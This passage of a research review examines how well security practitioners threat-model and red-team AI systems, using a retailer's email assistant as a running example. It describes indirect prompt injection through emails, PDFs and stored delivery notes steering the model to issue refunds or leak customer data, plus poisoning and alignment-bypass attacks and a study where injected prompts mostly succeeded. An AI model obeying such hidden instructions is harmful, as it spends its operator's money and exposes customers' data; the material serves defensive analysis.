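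Too few leaders answered to support a firm conclusion. No whole number out of 57 rounds to 50% (28 is 49% and 29 is 51%), so fewer than 57 leaders must have answered the question. Even with 56 random respondents, the margin of error on the difference between leaders and practitioners would be about 14 points, as large as the difference itself. The leaders were also a separate group, and nothing in the report indicates that they were the practitioners' own bosses. They may have worked at larger companies, which are more likely to have formal programmes. Bromiley adds that some leaders claimed to have a formal programme while still in the early stages of writing policy. But those answers came from 50% and 44% of leaders, which add up to less than 100%, so possibly nobody gave both.

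One SANS respondent said their job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore". In an interview for DSIT's breaches survey, someone at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business said they had pointed out during the rollout of a new customer-records system that it did not support multi-factor authentication. The company adopted the system anyway. These comments show that some staff see a risk and cannot stop it, which fits the leadership explanation, but two comments cannot show how common that is.

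### What the official UK figures add

The breaches survey deserves more weight than the industry surveys because Ipsos selected businesses at random from a national database. It interviewed most of them by telephone and weighted the answers to match the size, sector and region of UK businesses with employees. ISC2's sample is more than seven times as large, but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who chooses to answer. About a fifth of ISC2's respondents work for organisations with at least 20,000 employees, while 81% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten, according to DSIT's technical report.

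Of the businesses that were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, 24% (plus or minus about four points) said they had security practices or processes to manage its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The figures for charities were similar, at 27%, 37% and 28%. Some of the businesses had not started using AI and perhaps had nothing to protect yet. But even if all the businesses with such practices had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of adopters.

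These answers come from whoever the organisation considered most responsible for cybersecurity, and in most small businesses that person is not a specialist. In businesses with fewer than ten employees it was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% had someone in an IT role. In those with 10 to 49 employees it was most often a general office manager. Such a business has no security staff to train, so the distinction between too few security staff and too little knowledge barely applies. Many rely on an external security provider instead, including 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium-sized ones. The safety of their AI systems may therefore depend on what the provider knows, which the breaches survey did not cover.

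The word "practices" also covers many different measures. The 2024 survey asked 150 businesses that had, or intended to have, AI-specific practices to describe them. The most common answer was "firewalls for AI" (27%), followed by making sure that personal data did not reach third parties (19%). Some mentioned passwords or cyber insurance, and 5% named AI products that detect attacks, which is again using AI for security rather than securing AI. Only 2% mentioned staff training. Adversarial testing does not appear in the published list of answers, and 29% could not say what their practices were or would be. DSIT suggests that some of these respondents did not work in IT. If the 24% in the newer survey contains a similar mixture, the share of businesses whose practices would stop the retailer's malicious email is much lower than 24%.

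### Why 40% did not fall to 24%

In the 2024 survey, 40% of businesses using AI said they had AI-specific security practices, 47% said they had none and 13% were unsure. Most of the difference between this 40% and the newer 24% comes from which businesses were counted. The 40% covers only the 239 businesses already using AI, whereas the 24% also includes businesses adopting or considering it. Adding the 111 businesses in the 2024 sample that only planned to use AI, and assuming none of them had practices yet, lowers the 2024 figure to about 27%.

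Even the 27% and 24% figures cannot be compared reliably. IFF Research aimed to interview 50 businesses in each of seven groups of sectors, chosen because they used a lot of AI or ran critical infrastructure. It called 10,924 businesses and completed interviews with 3% of them. The survey over-represented medium and large companies by design, and IFF did not weight the results to correct for this because the sample was too small. DSIT says the results do not represent businesses in general.

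The businesses in the 2024 sample were also unusually careful about security. A third had carried out penetration testing in the previous year, compared with 11% in the 2023 breaches survey, and 59% had done a cyber risk assessment, compared with 29%. Such businesses would probably report more AI practices than the average business in any year. The answer options also changed. In 2024, AI users could answer yes, no or don't know, while the newer survey also recorded practices planned for the next 12 months, so a business with a half-written policy could report it as planned. The surveys suggest that well under half of businesses using AI had specific protections in either period, but they cannot show whether that share is rising or falling.

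### Measuring ability and counting staff

Asking people whether they lack a skill is a poor way to measure the skill. A team that has never heard of indirect prompt injection has no reason to list it as a need, but may report a critical shortage after watching a demonstration. Training could therefore raise reported need even as ability improves. Survey answers about attacks also depend heavily on wording. In ISC2's study, 11% of respondents had encountered data poisoning in the past year and 9% had encountered model theft. In the SANS survey, 42% selected "adversarial attacks on AI models" from a list of AI-enabled techniques. Security teams at similar organisations probably did not face such different rates of attack.

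Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), written with a consortium that Cisco leads, uses job adverts from the site Indeed across the G7 countries. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 28.5% of cybersecurity adverts asked for AI skills, twice the share of a year earlier. But AI security is only one of five skills that Cisco lists as recurring in these adverts, alongside Python, prompt and context engineering, coordinating agents, and running machine-learning systems in production. None of the eight most advertised roles, from security engineer to threat intelligence analyst, is specifically about securing AI. For the UK, TechRound quotes a government-commissioned estimate of 2,698 adverts a month in 2024 across all of cybersecurity.

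Job adverts are also an imperfect measure, because they miss employers that retrain existing engineers, as ISC2 recommends, and the same hard-to-fill job may be advertised several times. Adverts list the skills an employer wants, and the person it hires may not have them all.

There seems to be no published count of people whose main job is to secure AI systems, and no test of AI security skills given to a representative sample of security staff. The surveys show only that many security professionals and their managers believe they lack expertise in AI, and that most small British businesses have no security specialist of any kind, so they are very unlikely to have one for AI. For large companies, the figures don't show whether a typical security team has five people working on AI systems, one person doing so part-time, or nobody. Researchers could get much closer to an answer by asking companies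 how many people spend at least half their time securing AI systems, and which systems those people tested last month.

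## How well practitioners threat-model AI systems

A threat model is better evidence of what practitioners can do than a survey of how they rate their own skills, because someone else can check the threat model. The retailer's email assistant is a small enough system to show what a competent threat model contains.

### A threat model for the email assistant

The analyst starts with a data flow diagram, which has boxes for people, programs and stores of data, and arrows for the data moving between them. An email travels from the customer to the mail server, through the filter and into the software that builds the prompt. That software adds the standing instructions and the customer's order record, then sends everything to the model, which a supplier hosts. The model's output returns to the retailer's software, which then replies to the customer, looks something up in the order database or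 sends a refund to the payment tool. Refunds over £50 go through an employee first.

Next the analyst marks every place where text that the retailer did not write enters the system. The body of the email and its PDF attachments are easy to spot, but a delivery note that a customer typed into the order form weeks ago is harder because it now sits in the retailer's own database. Any of this text can steer the model, so the analyst should also treat the model's output as untrusted, including the summary that the approving employee reads.

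The analyst then checks each box and arrow against STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), which shares its name with an earlier method, reinterprets all six for AI systems. The table shows the original and reinterpreted categories applied to the retailer.

| Category | Conventional reading | STRIDE-AI reading |
|---|---|---|
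| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A stranger forges a customer's address to get their order details | Model impersonation: a counterfeit model service records the prompts that the retailer sends it |
| Tampering: altering data or code | An intruder changes prices in the order database | Poisoning: someone corrupts the data from which the model learns |
| Repudiation: denying an action | An employee denies having approved a refund | Loss of provenance: the log shows a refund but not the text that led the model to request it |
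| Information disclosure | An intruder copies the customer database | Model inversion: repeated questions recover personal data from the model's training |
| Denial of service | A flood of traffic stops the mail server | Resource exhaustion: a few emails make the model do very long, expensive work |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | An intruder takes over an administrator's account | Alignment bypass: clever wording gets the model past its safety training |

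A conventional analyst would probably fill in the middle column and miss most of the right-hand one. They might draw the arrow for PDFs and check the files for viruses, but not consider that a PDF can contain instructions the model might follow. A model builder would probably do the reverse, and might spend a week on poisoning without checking whether the lookup tool returns any customer's record to anyone who quotes an order number.

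The hidden refund note fits neither column well. The stranger never takes over an account, and the model need not violate its safety training, since paying refunds is its job. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify such attacks as alignment bypass, but the plain meaning of elevation of privilege describes this one better, because the stranger has gained authority to spend the retailer's money. The AI readings work best as additions to the original six, because an analyst who used them as replacements would miss the forged address and the stolen administrator's account.

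To rank the threats, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$R = L \times I$$

Likelihood runs from 1, for an attack that needs large resources and has no public tools, to 5, for one that a beginner can launch with automated tools. Impact runs from 1, for slightly worse answers, to 5, for a leak of personal data or the complete failure of safeguards. The product of the two is critical at 20 or more, high at 12 to 19, medium at 6 to 11, and low at 5 or less. The retailer might score a hidden instruction that extracts other customers' addresses at 4 × 5 = 20, a hidden refund request at 4 × 3 = 12, and poisoning of the supplier's training data at 1 × 5 = 5.

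These numbers depend on the deployment. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review that applies STRIDE to several language-model scenarios, adapts its severity scores to each one. The refund threat would nearly vanish if the assistant could only draft replies for a person to send. The numbers also depend on who assigns them. If a second analyst gave the address leak a likelihood of 3, it would drop from critical to high. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz have not yet tested whether different assessors agree.

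Finally, the analyst chooses mitigations, starting with the highest scores. The analyst can restrict the lookup tool to the records of the customer whose verified address sent the email, and have the payment software check refunds against the order price and a daily total. These limits take priority over changes to the filter, such as having it open PDFs, because they work even when the attack manipulates the model.

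Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a similar system, a test chatbot that answered product questions and read customers' emails. In their threat model, the emails were the main danger. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and about 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved text and wrapped emails in labelled tags, the success rate fell to 15%. They then lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2, which cut the risk score from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium).

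That second score looks too generous. At a 15% success rate, an attacker needs about seven emails, which are free to send. The paper does not describe any new attacks written to get round the tags, which a real attacker would try first. The researchers also judged success by what the chatbot said. In their main example, it said it had made an angry customer an administrator, but the paper mentions no tool that would have let it do so. The case, which used one small model, shows that the method can direct an analyst to a well-known danger, but it is weaker evidence that the analyst will know when that danger has been removed.

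### What practitioners knew before language models spread

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist (sometimes the same person) at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models. Of the 25 that answered the question properly, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28, apparently by mistake.) These organisations should have been better prepared than average, since 22 of the 28 worked in sensitive fields such as health, banking and cybersecurity.

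Only six of them were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". That may have been a reasonable ranking of risks in 2020, and people seldom study a threat they have decided to deal with later, so the low figures do not purely reflect ignorance.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) is the final version of the 2021 interview study of mental models. The researchers asked 15 people to draw their machine-learning systems and explain what could go wrong, and concluded that most did not understand the threats well enough to secure a system in use. But the participants described whole workflows with several components, while much of the academic research looked at a model in isolation. Thinking about systems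 this way is a useful start on a data flow diagram.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) measured the divide between machine learning and security knowledge. Of 139 practitioners, 82% said they knew machine learning, 34.5% security and 28.7% attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3% claimed all three, and about half said they knew machine learning but not security. The true figures were probably lower, because the researchers recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, and some people who declined to take part said they knew too little.

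People who knew more about attacks on models also worried about them more, which fits the view that practitioners overlook these threats because they do not know about them. However, worry could also lead people to read about attacks. Organisations had more defences in place if they had already encountered such threats or expected to become a target, so experience and motive mattered as well as knowledge.

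In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used interviews to study why companies left known defences unused. Others had usually blamed missing knowledge, but nobody had established the reason. They found that the barriers came from organisations as well as from what practitioners knew. A company that wanted better threat models would therefore have to change what it asks of its model builders as well as teach them.

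### What has changed, and what nobody has measured again

These studies mostly concerned older kinds of systems, such as models that classify images or flag fraud. Kumar and colleagues showed each organisation a list of attacks and asked which would hurt it most. Data poisoning came first with ten votes, and prompt injection was not on the list. Many of the listed attacks required some skill in machine learning, whereas writing the note in the retailer's inbox requires only plausible wording.

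The people who need this knowledge have also changed. A retailer that buys its model has little control over the training data, so its safety depends on the application developer who connects the model to the order database and the payment tool. The early studies cover these developers least.

Reference material has improved. Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on models, like the one the research organisation MITRE keeps for ordinary intrusions. MITRE now has one for AI, called ATLAS, and the security foundation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. An analyst who has never heard of indirect prompt injection can find it there in an afternoon. Nobody seems to have counted how many analysts do, or to have repeated either the 28-organisation study or the survey of 139 practitioners, so it is unclear how much the figure of five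 organisations in 28 has changed.

Recent studies offer only indirect evidence. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of staff who monitor networks for attacks, the researchers explained five risks specific to language models because participants knew security but not necessarily machine learning. This suggests that the researchers still expected the old divide between security and machine learning expertise, although they did not measure it.

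Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, studied banks and consultancies that use AI to gather information about attackers, and also asked how these institutions protect the AI models themselves. They found little monitoring for declining performance, little adversarial testing and few records that an auditor could use. Defenders also tended to underestimate what attackers could do, and so left threats out of their threat models. The interviewees included a head of cyber defence, and banks have more security staff and stricter supervisors than a typical retailer. However, the study had only six interviews and 14 survey responses, so the 28.6% of survey respondents who had directly encountered attacks or similar adversarial risks were four people.

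The recent result that is hardest to explain by a lack of knowledge comes from a study of developers. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI coding assistant. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, including some who had just described the relevant weaknesses. (Another passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out.) Only two caught a flaw that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the assistant's code trusted whatever user ID arrived with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained.

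Bappy and colleagues conclude that the lapse "is not primarily a knowledge problem", and blame coding assistants for presenting programming as a matter of making things work. Their observations support the first claim better than the second. They had no comparison group working without an assistant, and developers forgot about security long before assistants existed. The stakes were also low, and one participant said he would not have accepted the same code in his job. Knowledge still mattered, since the engineer who spotted the user ID had to know why it was important. If the same gap between knowing and doing affects threat modelling, a team could understand prompt injection and still leave PDFs off its diagram. In that case, a timely reminder, such as a required box on a form, might help more than another lecture.

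### Diagrams and language models as aids

Once a team has a list of possible threats, someone must decide which are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) planned an experiment on this step in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, a registered report, in which researchers publish their design before they collect the main data. In their pilot, 41 master's students received four and a half hours of training. Each student read about two routine software tasks and judged 20 threats, half real and half bogus. Some students had a data flow diagram, some had a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo), some had both and some had neither.

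| Aid | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model only | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and guessing by coin toss would score 10 on average. Students with the model accepted more of the real threats but also more of the bogus ones, so their overall accuracy hardly rose. Those with both aids did little better than chance. Every student who had the model took its first answer. The groups had only about ten students each, and the model is now very old, so the exact order of the four groups means little.

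Mbaka (2025) reported the results of the full experiment in workshop slides titled *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*. Having some extra material was no better than having none, and having both kinds was no better than having one. The slides do not give the number of participants or show whether they were the practitioners planned for in the registered report. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result from a related experiment with 98 students in two countries. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of events, rated data flow diagrams as more useful, but the diagrams had no significant effect on their judgements.

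The retailer still has reason to draw the diagram, because its main use is in listing threats, and the researchers supplied that list in both the pilot and the study of 98 students. Someone who draws an arrow from the order database to the prompt may notice the delivery note. The pilot's scenarios also involved ordinary software, so these results provide little evidence about how well people judge threats to an AI system.

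Researchers have also tested how well language models identify threats. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and worst on the threats that experts had found. Software matched the tools' threats to the human ones by comparing the meaning of the descriptions, so the scores depend partly on how accurate the matching was. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, a 2025 test on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, reported better results. The models worked quickly and suggested plausible threats missing from the reference list, though with less depth and reliability than experts.

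Experts disagree and overlook things too, so Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested tools against known flaws instead. They counted how many of the flaws deliberately built into two practice applications were covered by each tool's threats. Their own tool, which runs on GPT-5, covered 65 of 70, and Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool covered 39. One of the applications was a fake bank with an AI customer-support feature. The Microsoft tool missed all ten of the AI flaws, while the best runs of the new tool covered all ten. The Microsoft tool did well on familiar web flaws, much as the conventional analyst of the retailer's assistant would have.

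AI flaws made up ten of the new tool's 26-flaw lead, so it was also better on ordinary software. But the score does not penalise false alarms, so a tool that listed every textbook threat would get close to full marks. The new tool relies on a language model to remove invented threats. Mbaka and Tuma's students did badly at a similar task, telling real threats from bogus ones, when they followed a model's advice. GPT-5 is far stronger than the model in that study and may do this well. Adamov and colleagues leave the details of how invented threats are removed, and measures of precision, to later work.

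That experiment did not compare the tool with a human analyst, and evidence from elsewhere is limited. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review published in November, found only three suitable studies of language models in security planning, all in narrow settings. Models have also improved considerably since most of these tests, so the poor results from 2025 may understate what current tools can do.

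Better tools would not remove the need for skill. Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modelling, argues on the Shostack + Friends blog that people need some practice in threat modelling to judge a model's output. The output persuades readers because it sounds confident, and they skim it because it is tedious. At the retailer, a tool could probably identify hidden instructions in PDFs as a threat. Only someone who knew about the developer's shortcut through the finance account could add that to the list, unless the documents given to the tool mentioned it.

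### The charge against AI red teams

Kumar and colleagues described a sensible division of labour in which developers use threat modelling to work out how much harm an attack would do, and an independent red team tests how likely it is to succeed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams often skip the threat modelling. They say these teams attack the model, overlook easier routes to the same end, and seldom consider what real attackers want. As an example, they cite criticism that some research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden material) never considers whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search.

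A review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming found that none of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the attack, which is when a conventional red team and its client agree on the scope and the threat model. None reported scanning the surrounding system or analysing its weaknesses either. The conventional papers covered more of these stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

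This is good evidence about what researchers publish but weaker evidence about what working red teams do, because a paper that introduces a new attack has no client or planning stage to report, and company teams publish only a fraction of their work. Interviews with red teamers are a better source on practice. Other critics make a similar complaint. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming focuses too much on the behaviour of models and too little on the applications around them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that every exercise state which threat model it probes, but it shares three authors with the paper by Sinha and colleagues, so the two are not independent.

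A partial defence is that AI red teams do plan, but they start from harms, whereas conventional teams start from attackers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes them as mainly trying to cover everything harmful that a system might do, using detailed classifications of risk to organise their attacks. Some people go further and argue that AI differs so much from ordinary software that conventional security habits would hold the field back. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in the model or the software.

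Each approach suits a different kind of client. A company that releases a general-purpose model cannot know who will use it or what they will connect it to, so a list of possible harms is a reasonable place to start. The retailer knows what its assistant can reach, and its most likely attackers want refunds or customer data. If the retailer hires an AI red team but doesn't share its data flow diagram, the team may test thoroughly whether the model can be made to insult customers but never test the order lookup.

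## What training exists and whether it works

The retailer might decide that its main problem is a lack of knowledge and send one of its three security staff on a course. Some of the best-known options are new. CompTIA, an association that certifies IT workers, launched an AI security exam in February 2026, and the training company OffSec launched a course on attacking AI systems the next month.

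### Courses, certificates and practice labs

The SANS Institute's *SEC536* is the shortest of the courses compared below and prepares testers for a certificate from GIAC, a certification body linked to the institute. OffSec's *AI-300* covers similar attacks at greater length and costs at least $1,749. TryHackMe, a website of practice labs, requires the least experience. Its labs are deliberately vulnerable systems that trainees attack through a browser. BigFawn's *AI1 Exam Guide* explains how the AI1 certificate works.

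| | SEC536 (SANS) | AI-300 (OffSec) | AI1 (TryHackMe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three days with an instructor, or 18 hours alone | 50 to 100 hours | 40 to 60 hours |
| Entry requirements | Web and application security; AI experience helps but is optional | Solid security fundamentals and basic familiarity with language models | Basic security background; no AI experience |
| Tasks | 15 main labs, such as injecting prompts, poisoning an assistant's memory, stealing a model and attacking agents | 11 modules, ending with an attack on a simulated company | 25 online exercises in five modules |
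| Exam | Practical tasks on lab systems, under supervision | 24 hours attacking a simulated company under supervision, then up to 24 hours to write a report; pass mark 75 out of 100 | 13 practical scenarios within 48 hours, unsupervised; pass mark 70% |

SANS teaches trainees on SEC536 to hide instructions in documents, emails and web pages, so a tester who has taken the course should think of trying the retailer's PDF receipts. Threat modelling gets much less attention than attacking. None of the 15 main labs has "threat modelling" in its title. One of the 11 modules in the OffSec (2026) syllabus covers it, and teaches testers to find the valuable assets, trust boundaries and likely attack paths in a target. AI1 has a separate exam section on threat modelling, in which candidates analyse the architecture of AI systems and identify the risks. The examiners supply that architecture, but at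 work someone has to find out details such as whether a developer once connected the assistant through a finance account.

OffSec's exam comes closest to a real job. Candidates break into a network of ten machines by two routes. Two of the machines have no weaknesses, so a candidate can waste hours on them, as a real tester might. The published scoring implies that five of the eight scored machines involve attacks on AI, at 15 points each. If so, anyone who fails on two of them can score at most 70 and will not pass, however good they are at ordinary hacking.

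OffSec also expects candidates to use AI throughout the exam and warns that those who don't will probably find it extremely hard. Many testers now work this way, but a pass then reflects the combined ability of the candidate and the model. As models improve, the exam will get easier unless OffSec keeps changing it. The basic certificate never expires, although OffSec also awards a version that holders must renew every three years.

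Shorter exams test a narrower set of skills. CompTIA allows 60 minutes for up to 60 multiple-choice and practical questions. With 60 questions, that is a minute each, which is enough to recognise a prompt injection but not to find one that works once in 200 tries. ISACA's certificate is for managers and, according to *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*, is open only to people who already hold a CISM or CISSP. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* reports that 31% of the 90-question exam covers governance and programme management, which is closer to a risk owner's job than a tester's. *Course SEC411 Brochure* describes a two-day SANS course that requires no AI experience and is meant for analysts and engineers who defend systems.

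Small businesses with no security specialist need different training. In June 2026 the British government said in a written answer that it had recently completed pilot training workshops with various professions, including small businesses (UK Parliament, 2026). The answer doesn't say what the workshops taught, how many people came or whether anyone did anything differently afterwards.

Employers also train their own staff, but they have little reason to publish what they teach. Other practitioners teach themselves. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, a 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University, included a survey of 12 professionals in security or machine learning. Seven kept up with threats to machine learning, most often through social media such as X and LinkedIn. None mentioned capture-the-flag exercises, in which players attack a vulnerable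 system to find hidden text, although these are a popular way to learn ordinary hacking.

### Four kinds of evidence

Training can succeed in four ways: trainees may like it, learn from it, work differently afterwards, or make the systems they look after safer. Donald Kirkpatrick, an American researcher on workplace training, made similar distinctions in the 1950s. Success in one way doesn't guarantee success in another, since people can enjoy a course without learning anything or never use what they learned.

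Passing a 24-hour practical exam is much better evidence of learning than passing a quiz. But it tells us more about the candidate than about the course, because a skilled tester might have passed without any training. GIAC's new certificate has little track record yet, since GIAC will sell it only with a related course until February 2027.

*TrainShield* (Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that interrupts people when they open a suspicious page or try to submit a card number, then gives them a short lesson or quiz written by a language model. In a preliminary study, users thought it made them more aware of risks and preferred it to long conventional courses. These results are a good reason to develop the idea further, but people's opinion of a lesson is a poor guide to whether they will avoid malicious links afterwards.

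Of the studies in the table below, only the Carnegie Mellon one concerns attacks on AI. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to staff who defend New York City's computer systems. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, studied ordinary employees at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation.

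| Study | Liked it | Learned something | Worked differently | Systems became safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*: 15 students | Keener on such exercises for learning about machine learning, slightly less keen on them for security | 12 solved one exercise; nobody solved the other | Not measured | Not measured |
| Stevens and colleagues: 25 security staff | 23 found it useful straight afterwards, 24 a month later | 69% of comprehension answers correct after training, 78% a month later | 20 said they used it in their daily work a month later | New controls stopped five account hijackings and uncovered three server flaws, but there was no control group |
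| Ho and colleagues: 19,789 healthcare staff | Not measured | Not measured | Trained groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer simulated phishing emails | Not measured |

### Interest without proof of skill

The Carnegie Mellon researchers recruited 15 students who described themselves as security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and paid them $50 each for an hour. Fourteen had done such exercises before. They had 15 minutes for each of two exercises and answered questions about their attitudes before and after.

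In the exercise that 12 of them solved, students typed sentences into a small program that sorts text by product category. The program retrained itself on each sentence, and the students had to make it at least 80% confident on six test cases. This shows how users can change a model that keeps learning from them, but the students weren't attacking anything. The other exercise was a poisoning attack, in which students had to feed misleading text to a bakery's chatbot until it mistook a cookie for another product and customers could no longer order that cookie. No student carried out the attack the study was meant to teach, although about half thought 15 minutes was long enough.

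After the exercises, more students disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. An hour with researchers who plainly believe the two are related could change students' opinions without improving their skills. The researchers did not test the students' knowledge, compare them with an untrained group or follow up later. The bakery's chatbot used an older kind of text classifier, not a language model, so even a student who had beaten it would not have practised prompt injection.

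The study's survey of professionals provides no stronger evidence. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* reports that people with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. If true, this would support teaching security to model builders. But according to the appendix, the question behind this result was whether "machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem", which doesn't measure worry. Either the appendix has the wrong question number or the correlation is with enthusiasm for machine learning. The result would be fragile in either case, because it comes from only 12 people and is one of six such tests.

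### What trained staff did back at work

The best evidence that threat-modelling training changes people's work is from a 2017 study, before language models were in common use. It took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's systems and had not used threat modelling before. Of its 67 staff, 25 completed the study. They had worked in IT and security for nearly 15 years on average, but none had ever applied a threat-modelling method.

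The two-hour training began with a one-hour class, in which staff practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and a fictional online shop. Each then spent an hour with an instructor applying the method to their own job. They identified the asset on which everything else depended, worked out what it needed to function, and asked what could take each of those things away and who might exploit that. They then wrote a plan to prevent it. These steps took 37 minutes on average.

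Two of the agency's senior leaders then judged the plans without knowing who had written them. They thought 24 of the 25 were at least somewhat likely to deal with the threats, but that only 16 were detailed enough to put into practice. The plans included 147 separate measures. Staff said about a third were new, another third improved on existing defences, and the agency already had the rest.

Stevens and colleagues followed the results for 120 days. The agency introduced multi-factor authentication for 80 accounts, which blocked attempts to take over five privileged accounts. In a 24-hour trial, outside researchers found three previously unknown flaws in a public web server, and the agency fixed them. It also installed 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring, and these detected 541 intrusion attempts.

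The five accounts are the most convincing result, because the attackers got as far as a defence that had not existed before the training. The 541 attempts are harder to interpret. Nobody had counted attempts on those machines before, so there is no earlier figure, and the study cannot show how many would have succeeded without the sensors. Participants had also volunteered, and one of the paper's authors worked for the agency. There was no control group, so any two hours of structured discussion might have produced similar plans.

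These results fit the knowledge explanation less well than they first appear to, because security staff with 15 years' experience had surely heard of multi-factor authentication. The training seems to have given them time to think about their own systems and a clear way to present their conclusions to managers who were willing to act. Within a week, staff put an "urgent priorities" board on a meeting-room wall, and the agency's leaders later made it part of formal project management. Of the five people who did not take up the method, four said they were too busy and one wanted more training. If the retailer's managers were set on the launch date, the same two hours of training might produce a good plan but no new controls.

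### Why phishing lessons achieved so little

The San Diego trial had the control group that New York lacked. UC San Diego Health randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, people who clicked the link in an email saw a lesson. The lesson was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or specific to the email they had clicked on. People in the control group who clicked saw an error page.

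Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), a statistically significant but small effect. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found that people who had recently completed the organisation's compulsory annual security course clicked about as often as people who had completed it long before.

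The effect was small partly because people saw a lesson only if they clicked, so about 90% of staff got no teaching from the first email. Most of those who saw a lesson ignored it. More than half of the visits to the lesson page ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. In one earlier laboratory study, by contrast, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. Ho and colleagues think this difference helps explain why laboratory studies of phishing training have been much more encouraging than workplace trials.

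People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who saw one and left. Finishing a page of static advice brought no such benefit, which suggests that finishers being more careful people does not fully explain the difference.

These figures are weak evidence of whether a three-day course can make someone a better red teamer. The trial measured quick reactions, such as whether a nurse who is busy with something else, and didn't choose to be trained, notices a phishing email within a few seconds. Threat modelling is slow, deliberate work, and a tester on SEC536 has usually chosen the subject, spends days on it and will later have hours to examine a system. The results probably apply better to the retailer's employee who approves large refunds, because that employee also makes quick decisions in the middle of other work. An annual slideshow about prompt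 injection is therefore unlikely to change many of those decisions.

Some of the lessons do apply to specialists. If San Diego had compared click rates before and after training, a phishing email that was easier to recognize in the later month would have made the training look effective. A red teamer's results also depend on the target, so a tester who finds more flaws after a course may just have been given a weaker system. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which security quiz scores rose after training but fell back to their earlier level within four or five months. They also describe a trial in which emails that only warned of consequences for clicking again worked as well as training, so part of a course's benefit may come from the reminder.

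### A trial that would answer the question

None of these studies followed people trained in AI red teaming back to their jobs. A useful trial would randomly assign working security staff to three groups. One would take a course, another would get a one-page checklist of AI attacks, and the third would take the course later. If the checklist did as well as the course, the retailer could save a lot of money.

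Four to six months later, each person would spend two days on a copy of an email assistant like the retailer's, with 20 flaws planted in it. They would write a threat model and then test the system. Some flaws should be undocumented, so that participants can find them only by questioning a developer. Assessors who don't know which group a person was in would count the flaws found and the false alarms.

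The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

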